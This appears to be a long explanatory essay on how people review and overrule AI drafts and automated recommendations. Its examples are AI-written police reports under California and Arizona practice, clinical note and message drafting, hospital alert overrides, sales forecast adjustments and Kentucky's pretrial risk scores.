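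A department that follows the law firm's advice will keep more than the law requires, which does little harm. But a defence lawyer who relies on it may ask for an edit history that nobody had to keep. If an officer adds a sentence to the draft and deletes it after talking to her sergeant, the statute does not require a record of that sentence. The audit trail must identify the person who used the AI, but it need not name a sergeant who changed the report himself.

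The law covers tools that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot. Police1 describes a federal case in Chicago in which evidence emerged that at least one immigration agent had used ChatGPT in preparing a use-of-force report. The law also has no rule on when a department must give the first draft to the defence, so the ordinary rules on disclosing evidence apply.

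Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. It requires each agency to have a policy on generative AI, and it requires a disclaimer and a certification by the author on reports written with it. As worded in Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205*, a 2026 bill to amend the law, the certification states that the author has read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. A lawyer in Utah can thus learn that a model helped write a report and that the officer claims to have checked it, but cannot see the text the officer was checking if the department has discarded the draft.

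### "Refused" or "did not respond"

Suppose an officer finds a man sitting on the steps of a closed shop at night and twice tells him to stand up. The recording has no reply. Draft One produces the sentence "I ordered him to stand up and he refused." The officer changes "refused" to "did not respond" and signs the report. Prosecutors charge the man with wilfully obstructing the officer.

The difference matters to that charge, because refusing is a choice and a man who did not respond may not have heard. If the department has kept only the signed report, the man's lawyer sees "did not respond" and has no reason to think the wording was ever different. If the lawyer also has the first draft, he knows that it said "refused" and that someone changed it. He can play the recording, confirm that it contains no spoken refusal, and ask the officer why "refused" was wrong. If she testifies that the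 man did refuse, the lawyer can ask why she signed a report without that word.

But several explanations fit the two texts. The officer may have watched the video and seen that the man was wearing earphones, which would greatly help the defence. She may have thought he heard her but been unwilling to swear to it. Her sergeant may have told her to describe behaviour and leave out conclusions. Or she may have needed to change a few more words to meet her department's minimum, in which case the edit is almost no evidence about the man.

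A review note could explain a change to the draft: "Changed 'refused' to 'did not respond'. I replayed both orders and heard no answer. On the video he is wearing earphones and looking at his phone. I don't know whether he heard me." The lawyer can check the video for the earphones. The model had only the audio, so it could not have mentioned them, and the officer did not add them to the report. The note therefore also reveals an omission in the signed report.

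A first draft would be even more useful if the edit had gone the other way. If the model had written "did not respond" and the officer had changed it to "refused", the lawyer could tell from the draft that she had added the accusation. He would still need to know why she made the change, because she might have seen the man shake his head.

#### Words the officer supplied

The first draft may also contain more than the model's own words. Before generating it, the officer may have typed "guy wouldn't get up" into the box for additional details. Draft One works such details into the narrative, so "refused" may be the model's rewording of her account. A lawyer comparing the first draft with the report would then attribute to the model a claim that came from the officer.

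Axon does not store what officers type or say at this stage, and its audit trail records only that they supplied something. The statute's phrase "produced solely by artificial intelligence" fits Draft One badly because the software writes the draft, but the officer may have contributed facts not in the recording. It is also unclear which version the software keeps if an officer discards one draft, adds details and generates another.

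Storing the details the officer enters would do much to fix this, and would also preserve what may be her only independent written account. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* describes the American Civil Liberties Union's argument that officers should record their memories before an AI narrative can contaminate them. Draft One asks for additional details at the right time, after the incident and before the officer sees the draft, but it currently discards them after use.

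### The case against keeping drafts

Axon's product manager said that not storing drafts benefits customers, who would not have to worry about extra copies "floating around". This is a fair concern because police reports contain private information about victims and witnesses, but departments already protect the final reports and the recordings, which contain much of the same information.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill on broader grounds. It feared that a disclosure on every page would make reports look unreliable even when officers had used AI only to correct grammar, and that a clerical failure to keep drafts could look like misconduct. It also objected to the cost of keeping "all drafts", although by then the bill covered only the first. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the bill would cost possibly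 more than $150,000 statewide, across about 600 agencies. At $150,000, the average is $250 per agency, which is a weak reason not to keep a text file. Rules for financial audits let auditors discard superseded drafts, but a person usually wrote those drafts.

A more serious worry is that a court could treat the model's mistakes as the officer's own statements. A line in the draft such as "I ordered him to stand up and he refused" sounds like the officer speaking. A lawyer could present it as her first account and the signed report as a change of story, even if she had only corrected the software's error.

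Under Section 13663, no draft created with AI counts as an officer's statement, apart from the official report. The lawyer in the example can still use the first draft to ask what the officer read and why someone changed it, but should not present "refused" as something the officer said. If the officer leaves "refused" in the report she signs, it becomes her statement, and she has verified that the facts are true and correct.

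Keeping the draft can also make it harder for officers to blame the AI for disputed statements. EFF expects that an officer whose testimony contradicts her report will say, "the AI wrote that and I didn't edit well enough." That excuse is weaker if the disputed sentence is missing from the first draft, though she could still argue that it came from another draft if the agency stores only one of several. If the sentence is there, the model may have written it, and a lawyer can ask why she signed the report. The rule works less well when the officer typed the disputed claim herself, because her words then survive only in a document that the law does not treat as her statement.

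Writing reasons would add to officers' work, and the drafting tools may not save them much time. In July 2025 the Assembly committee's staff knew of only one randomised trial of such tools, which found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports. Requiring a reason for every edit would be excessive, and it would be enough to require one for changes to what somebody did, said or intended. That would cover a word like "refused" but not grammar or word order.

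### The first year of retained drafts

Draft One can now comply with the California law, but only if a department turns on draft retention. Axon leaves this setting off by default to avoid storing drafts before departments have updated their policies. A California department that overlooks the setting will break the law with its first Draft One report unless officers save the drafts another way.

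A second setting applies a department's retention policy for recordings to drafts as well, so the software deletes a draft once all the recordings it was based on have been deleted. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, it will lose drafts that the law requires it to keep. Axon warns in its guide against using the setting in that case. It also explains that the software still does not save edited versions, so nobody can use the software to recover the edits made between the first draft and the report.

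The product has improved in other ways. Administrators can run a report on Draft One use across the department, a feature EFF did not find in the 2025 documentation. The audit trail now also records when someone downloads or deletes an original draft or changes the retention settings.

There appears to be no public count of how many Californian agencies keep first drafts as the law requires. Some avoided the problem for a time by restricting AI use. In December 2025 the San Diego Police Department (2025) ordered its staff not to use AI programs without its approval. By 31 July 2026 it was asking vendors about tools that would help officers write reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool. Its police department's chief information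 officer described the requirement that officers review their reports as a safeguard. Like the Home Office's rule that caseworkers must read the transcript, this requirement leaves open how to prove that the review took place.

#### Two rulings in Arizona

No published California ruling appears to have relied on a retained draft. The most relevant decisions come from Arizona, where a court commissioner had to assess AI-assisted reports with little evidence of what the model had contributed beyond a disclosure.

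In the first case, a state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drink-driving on 29 October 2026 and used a product called Truleo to write his statement. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026) reports that the disclosure described the facts as based solely on the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel noted that the original account was not in the papers. He could not tell whether the officer or the model had written the allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the driver. The release did not prevent prosecutors from charging him. Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI* reports that the state police say officers must check drafts against the footage and supervisors must review them.

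The second case involved a Draft One report on a domestic disturbance in Gilbert on 12 November. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Fenzel found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the model had contributed. He rejected the most serious charge because the facts in the report did not support it. These are early decisions by one commissioner, and Gilbert police say they know of no colleague of his who has raised the same concern.

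In both cases, Fenzel could have answered part of his question by comparing the first draft with the signed report to see how far they differed. In the drink-driving case he also wanted the trooper's original account. If the trooper had dictated that account, California's law might not have preserved it, because the audit trail has to identify only "video and audio footage".

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes serious crime in the area, tried to solve the problem with better wording. Two days before the Gilbert arrest, it sent police agencies a sample disclosure in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer. That would describe Draft One poorly, because it composes the narrative from a transcript. Even where the disclosure is accurate, officers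 would attach the same paragraph to every report, so Fenzel could not use it to tell what the model had contributed to the report in front of him.

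## AI drafts and overruled alerts in hospitals

In the two Arizona cases, the commissioner could not measure how much the officers had changed the model's text. Hospitals can often measure such changes, because their record systems log which AI drafts doctors use and how much of each draft they keep. These counts are poor evidence of checking, since a doctor may rewrite half a draft and leave a dangerous error in it. Older hospital software is more useful here because it often lets doctors type a reason when they dismiss an automatic warning about a drug or a test. Researchers in Boston used such reasons to find faults in more than a quarter of their hospitals' warning rules.

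### Replies to patients' messages

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and a language model can draft the reply for the doctor to edit and send. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they gave 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 AI drafts to review, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

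In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed a child's diabetic emergency. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An auditor who counted edits would have mistaken those doctors for careful reviewers.

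The experiment was small. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient depended on the answers, or more careful because they knew that researchers would look at what they sent. The researchers suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, better drafts could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Doctors answering real patients seem more sceptical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies, in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time on replying and sent longer answers. In examples from that study,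 doctors kept the model's pleasantries and changed the substance. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes some of the extra editing to errors and some to unnecessary detail.

These findings are compatible with the simulation, in which more than half of Biro's doctors also edited each faulty draft and several of them still missed the error. The live studies show that doctors change a lot of text, but they don't show how many of the model's mistakes reach patients.

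Low use of drafts is hard to interpret too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the system logs of 75 clinicians at a large New York health system and put overall use of the drafts at 19.4%. Counting every unused draft as an override could exaggerate how demanding these clinicians were, because the software also drafted answers to the 80% of messages that received no response, and many of those may have needed none. Use also rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the prompt, so it depended partly on how the drafts read.

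### Notes written from recorded consultations

Other tools transcribe a consultation and use a language model to draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor who signs the note was in the room, so she can check the draft against her memory. An asylum caseworker reading someone else's interview may be unable to do this. The doctor's memory is less reliable after she has seen 20 patients in a day.

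*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors in such notes. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations in each of 18 experiments, which used different prompts and procedures, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked any that the transcript did not support as hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript and marked an omission wherever the note left out something clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

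| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm than omissions, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A reviewer who only checked whether each statement in the note was true would be looking for fewer than a quarter of the major errors (84 of 370).

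About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. If a patient says she gets chest pain on the stairs and the note reads "no chest pain", the error looks like the routine negative findings around it. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

#### How much the prompt matters

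Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. In one series, changes to the prompt reduced the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none, and the minor ones from 130 to 54. Another change, having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, made the notes worse. They contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with four in an experiment that used a structured prompt without that step. The model and the consultations were the same throughout, so a hospital needs to know which prompt produced last year's notes to judge how far to trust them.

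The best prompts did very well. The last experiment in that series produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. An earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. On those figures, a doctor who signs a good draft unread might file a better note than she would have written, which is a serious argument against requiring heavy review of every note.

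The comparison calls for caution because Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to score them, so the best results may not carry over to new patients. They list Tortus AI as their employer in the preprint and report in the published paper that the first prompts came from the company's product. They tested only GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023, so the rates may not apply to the models hospitals use now. Omissions may still outnumber false statements in newer models, because any summary has to leave things out and a model can omit something important.

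### What a count of edits can show

Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Counted in words, deleting "no" from "no chest pain" is a distance of 1, and deleting "Thank you so much for reaching out to us about this today" is a distance of 12. An average distance per draft therefore gives the second edit 12 times the weight of the first, even though the first may change the patient's treatment and the second only shortens the message.

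Counting only factual corrections would remove that problem, but a low count would still have two explanations. Suppose two hospitals each log 20 factual corrections per 100 notes.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 drafts | 25 | 60 |
| Share the doctors catch | 80% | One-third |
| Corrections in the log | 20 | 20 |
| Errors left in signed notes | 5 | 40 |

Hospital B's catch rate is the same as that of the doctors in Biro's study when they reviewed faulty drafts. Anyone who saw only the logs would think the two hospitals were equally safe. If corrections at Hospital B fell from 20 to 10, managers might conclude that the model had improved when the doctors had actually stopped reading closely.

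To tell whether few corrections mean good drafts or weak review, a hospital needs to estimate how many errors the drafts contained. It could have a second clinician check a sample of the original drafts against the recordings without seeing what the first doctor changed. Suppose the doctors corrected 20 errors in the sample, the second clinician finds 30, and ten errors are on both lists. The second clinician has found half of the errors the doctors corrected. If she also found half of all the errors, the total is about 60, and the doctors caught a third of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true total is probably higher, because readers often overlook the same errors.

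The hospital can only do this if it keeps the recording or transcript and the first draft, at least for the sample.

It is easier to identify a bad review from logs than to confirm a good one. The notes in Asgari's experiments averaged 29 sentences, and a doctor who signs a note of that length four seconds after opening it has not read it. A doctor who keeps it open for six minutes may have read it carefully or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

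The doctor could resolve some of this with a very short review note. For the patient with chest pain, she might write: "Draft said no chest pain. She told me she gets it on the stairs, so I changed this and added an ECG to the plan." A colleague can then see that the doctor compared the draft with what she remembered, and that the correction affected the treatment. As with police reports, it would be enough to require a reason for substantive changes, which here means changes to a symptom, a diagnosis, a medicine or the plan.

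### What doctors typed when they dismissed alerts

Long before hospitals had language models, their record systems checked patients' data against fixed rules and showed doctors an alert when a rule applied. For example, if a patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has low potassium, an alert suggests a potassium supplement. Doctors can follow or override the alert, and some systems let them type a comment explaining why.

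At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, these comments were kept for audits and normally did not reach anyone who could act on them. A student researcher reviewing overridden alerts noticed by chance that some comments were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether such comments could help them find faulty rules (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

They collected the alerts staff saw between May 2015 and March 2017. During that time, 282 rules triggered at least one alert, and 120 of those drew ten or more comments. Aaron read a random sample of up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 in all, and compared the complaints with the patients' charts and the logic of the rule. A second researcher reviewed the findings for each rule, and the two discussed any disagreement until they agreed.

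They found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken, meaning each had produced at least one alert that its own stated conditions did not call for. Another 13 worked as designed but ignored something important in the chart. Together these 75 rules were 27% of all rules active in the period.

The comments often pointed to the cause. Doctors objected to the digoxin alert with remarks such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium, and the alert was for levels below 3.0). The alert went off when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood sample had spoiled) in the field meant for a number, as it sometimes did. After a repair, the rule produced 474 alerts a week instead of 977. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one, because the software filed carvedilol, a beta blocker, under a different class of drug.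 One doctor had typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" A third rule asked for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

#### Finding the useful comments

With more than 36,000 comments to go through, the team also looked for a quick way to decide which rules to investigate first. Ranking the rules by how often doctors commented on them was worse than picking at random. Only eight of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected in a random 20. Ranking them with a list of words and punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier trained on comments that Aaron had labelled by hand found 17, too small an improvement to justify the labelling.

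Partners therefore stayed with the word list. Its staff now receive a daily email with every comment from the past 24 hours, and the software highlights the cranky ones. The comments average 25 characters, so staff can read them all.

As with edits, the content of the comments was a good guide to faulty rules, but the number of comments was a poor one. The 27% figure does not mean that 27% of alerts were wrong, because a single misfire was enough to classify a rule as broken. It also understates the number of faulty rules, because the researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. Doctors could comment only when an alert appeared, so a rule that failed to trigger an alert when it should have would have drawn no complaint.

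The method should work less well on language models than on fixed rules. A broken rule makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so ten doctors end up complaining about one fault, but a model may make a different mistake each time. Still, changing the prompt removed dozens of major omissions in Asgari's results, which suggests that some of a model's errors have a common cause in the prompt. If 30 doctors at a hospital write that the draft left out a dose, the people who maintain the tool have a good idea where to look for the cause.

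### Typed reasons and menu choices

Many hospitals have doctors choose from a menu of override reasons, because typing a reason takes time. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of these choices from ten American sites for alerts warning that two drugs might interact badly. Doctors overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and gave a reason for 71% of the overrides.

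Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of the choices: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Any of these may be a sound medical judgment, but "benefit outweighs risk" applies to almost every prescription and names neither the benefit nor the risk. "Will monitor" states only an intention. At nearly all the sites, the doctor had to order the monitoring separately, so a later reader would have to search the chart to find out whether she did.

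Some of the reasons doctors selected for overriding drug interaction alerts cannot have been their real ones. Seven of the ten sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", usually because they used one menu for every type of drug alert. Doctors picked an irrelevant reason almost 85,000 times. Others chose "defer to pharmacist" for orders they had placed themselves, although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist.

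Wright and colleagues suggest that shorter and more relevant menus could make the reasons more accurate. A short menu does not guarantee that doctors will give a reason, however. Two sites offered only three choices each, and doctors gave a reason for 82% of overrides at one and 8% at the other. The study's totals also mostly reflect a single site, which required a reason for every override and supplied two-thirds of all the reasons.

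*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* shows the limits of menus even more clearly. It covers more than four million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. For 43% of overrides, staff chose the most common of the 11 menu options, "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. For another 38%, they selected nothing.

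Free-text reasons were no more useful there. Staff typed something for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen.

The Boston comments were more informative, probably because they were optional. Doctors who had nothing to say could leave the box empty, and those who wrote were often annoyed enough to explain what was wrong. Optional comments suit a hospital that wants to find faulty rules, since it needs only a few good comments on each rule. They are much less useful to a patient who wants to know why her own doctor dismissed a warning, because most overrides will have no comment. Making comments compulsory would put one in every file, but the Saudi entries show that it may not be very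 useful. Whether having to give reasons changes people's decisions is a separate question.

Where a system collects both menu choices and typed reasons, the typed ones tend to explain more. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common menu choices were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The 98 typed comments included actual reasons for refusing, such as that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for the treatment.

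A menu can only list the reasons its designers thought of. The doctor whose patient used cyclosporine eye drops could at best have chosen something like "inaccurate warning". If many doctors chose that, the hospital would learn that the rule had a problem, but someone would still have to find out that it didn't account for how patients took the drug. For AI drafts, a menu could record the type of change, such as "corrected a medicine" or "added a missing symptom", so that the hospital can count them. The doctor would then type a few words only for changes that affect care. But typed reasons can compromise privacy. Wright and colleagues left them out of their study because they frequently contained confidential health information and sometimes passwords.

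### Would a written reason help or harm the doctor?

Doctors have a strong reason to dislike this record-keeping, since a patient's lawyer may read what they write. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which more than 52% of respondents named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress.

Jurors seem to judge doctors harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that turns out to be right. In an experiment published in June 2025, Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when it did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI system had also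 missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they learned how often the system's "nothing found" results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it can be wrong.

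In an earlier experiment on treatment rather than diagnosis, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American experiments as showing that jurors are more likely to hold a doctor liable if the doctor rejected the AI's advice.

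None of these experiments tested whether a written reason changes the verdict. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up by Bernstein's group, published in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The researchers gave 282 people one of two versions of a case in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of those told that the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, found that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of those told that he read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

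This difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points if the two groups were of equal size, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading every scan twice takes longer, and said each practice must weigh the time against the legal protection.

The researchers told the participants about the first reading, but a radiologist in a real trial would have to prove that he read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The time in the system log is good evidence of this if the software saves his initial conclusion before showing him that result. Otherwise, the jury has only his testimony, given several years later.

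#### When the reason turns out to be wrong

Suppose a radiologist overrides a flag and writes, "AI marks a possible bleed on the left. I read the scan before seeing this and found none. The bright spot is a calcification and is unchanged from the 2023 scan." The patient did have a bleed. Her lawyer now has proof that the radiologist saw the warning and dismissed it. But an expert can open the 2023 scan, and if the same spot is there, the jury may accept that a careful radiologist could have made this mistake. If the spot isn't there, or the log shows that the radiologist never opened the 2023 scan, the note will badly damage his defense.

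A specific reason therefore helps doctors who checked carefully and harms those who did not. A vague one, such as "AI finding reviewed, disagree", is likely the worst option for the doctor, because it proves that he knew about the warning but doesn't tell the jury why he disagreed. Wright and colleagues list legal protection among the purposes of override reasons, since a reason written at the time may be useful if a patient alleges malpractice.

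How much a radiologist risks by noting an overruled alert also depends on whether the hospital keeps the AI's findings. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store them permanently with the images. The patient's lawyer can then see that the AI flagged the scan and that the report doesn't mention it, so the radiologist gains very little by leaving it out. If the hospital deletes the findings, the radiologist's note may be the only evidence of the warning. He would then have a personal interest in writing nothing, even though a note would give the patient a better chance of finding out what happened.

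Hospitals that demand reasons only for disagreement could also push radiologists to agree with the AI, because agreeing would take less writing. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both of Bernstein's studies, says that radiologists already have reasons not to contradict the AI, since a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". This caution leads to unnecessary scans, tests and worry for patients. It would be fairer to ask every radiologist to record a conclusion before seeing the AI's result, because that takes the same effort whether or not the two match.

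Fear of lawsuits could also make the reasons less useful to the hospital. The doctor who typed "you are stupid" at the beta-blocker alert probably did not expect a jury to read it. If doctors expect lawyers to read every comment, they will write more guardedly, and a hospital that relies on blunt complaints to find faulty software will find fewer faults. Aaron and colleagues recommend putting a contact link inside each alert so that users can report problems directly. Doctors could then send complaints about the software to the people who maintain it, and reserve the patient's record for explaining their treatment decisions. If a software fault affected the patient's care, they should mention it in both places.

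## What happens when people must give reasons for overruling a model

Doctors who must type a reason before overruling an alert sometimes enter random letters, which are useless as a record. The requirement could still be worthwhile if it made people decide more carefully. An older experiment with statistical forecasts suggests that it can, probably because having to give a reason discourages people from changing forecasts that were already good. People who review AI drafts often do the opposite and let errors through, and requiring reasons only for changes could make that worse.

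### Changing a statistical forecast

Companies often use software to forecast sales from past figures. Suppose the software predicts that an ice cream maker will sell 10,000 tubs next week. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to run a promotion should raise the figure, because past sales don't reflect it. But planners also change forecasts for weaker reasons, such as a feeling that the number looks wrong. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that staff at four large companies adjusted forecasts too often.

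Goodwin (2000) tested ways to help people make better use of statistical forecasts when special events sometimes disrupt a regular pattern. One method kept the statistical forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it. Another required participants to record a reason for any change. Participants used the forecasts better and predicted more accurately under both methods. A third method, which had participants enter the size of their adjustment (such as "plus 2,000") instead of a new total, was less successful.

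The rule may also have discouraged some useful changes. For example, some participants may have left a forecast alone before a special event because they did not want to explain themselves. But since accuracy rose, the rule must have prevented or improved enough harmful changes to outweigh any useful ones it discouraged.

It is also unclear how much the reasons themselves contributed. People who only had to ask before changing a forecast also did better, without giving reasons, so part of the benefit may come from making people pause. Goodwin et al. list a required reason among the ways that forecasting software can restrict its users. For example, the software could refuse to produce forecasts for other products until the user has explained the last adjustment. Such a requirement mainly discourages changes, so it helps only if people are more often wrong than right when they interfere.

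No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether making people explain their changes to a language model's output improves the result. Goodwin's finding may not carry over. A planner finds out within a week or two how many tubs the company sold, while a caseworker may never learn that a summary left out a threat. Reviewers may also change too little rather than too much. The doctors in the simulation of replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so discouraging changes would not have helped them, though it might help reviewers who rewrite sound drafts.

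### Accountability and automated aids

Requiring a written reason is one form of accountability, the expectation that a person may have to answer for a decision. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that surprisingly little research covers accountability when people work with automation. The thesis cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), one of the few studies it mentions, as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

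Other work by the same group shows the kinds of mistakes to be prevented. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

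The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors, because students thought on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, and they were actually right 94% of the time. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, while the others responded correctly to 84.

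In each of these errors, the student either followed the aid's recommendation or did nothing when it gave no prompt. A rule requiring a written reason for each departure from the aid would not have applied to any of these errors.

Professional pilots proved harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Varying how accountable they made the pilots had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

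That second result comes from comparing the pilots afterwards, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel accountable. The pilots may also have felt so responsible before the experiment that it could do little to increase the feeling. Caseworkers, police officers and doctors already sign for their decisions, so they may resemble the pilots more than the students. If so, having them tick another box to confirm that they take responsibility is unlikely to change much.

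### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky tried requiring judges to give reasons for overruling a model in real cases. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to use such an assessment (The Intercept, 2020). The checklist used at the time gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for their criminal history. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A court official phoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release.

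From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from this default but had to give a reason, according to Albright (2019) in the conference talk *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a few words, such as "flight risk", to the official on the phone were enough.

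Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but it would have risen to 100% if every judge had always followed the default.

Albright finds a larger effect because she measured whether the judge required money, not whether the defendant was released. Using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, she estimates that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The two results are compatible if many defendants had already been posting the money, because they would have been released with or without the requirement.

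The effect on releases seems to have faded. According to The Intercept, Stevenson found that Kentucky's judges returned to their earlier ways. Albright's 15 points are a two-year average, which can hide a decline. Judges elsewhere may lose interest in risk scores too. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges sentencing people for felonies appeared to use the scores less over time. Having to say "flight risk" would do little to prevent this, because the phrase is just as easy to say after many cases.

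#### Which defendants

Judges followed the recommendation much more often for some defendants than for others. Before the change, 60% of defendants with a score of 0 avoided money bail, and Albright estimates that the change raised that share by about 15 percentage points. Among defendants with a score of 13, just below the high-risk line, 18% avoided money bail before the change, and the estimated increase was about 10 points. These figures imply that judges still overruled the recommendation for about a quarter of the first group and nearly three-quarters of the second.

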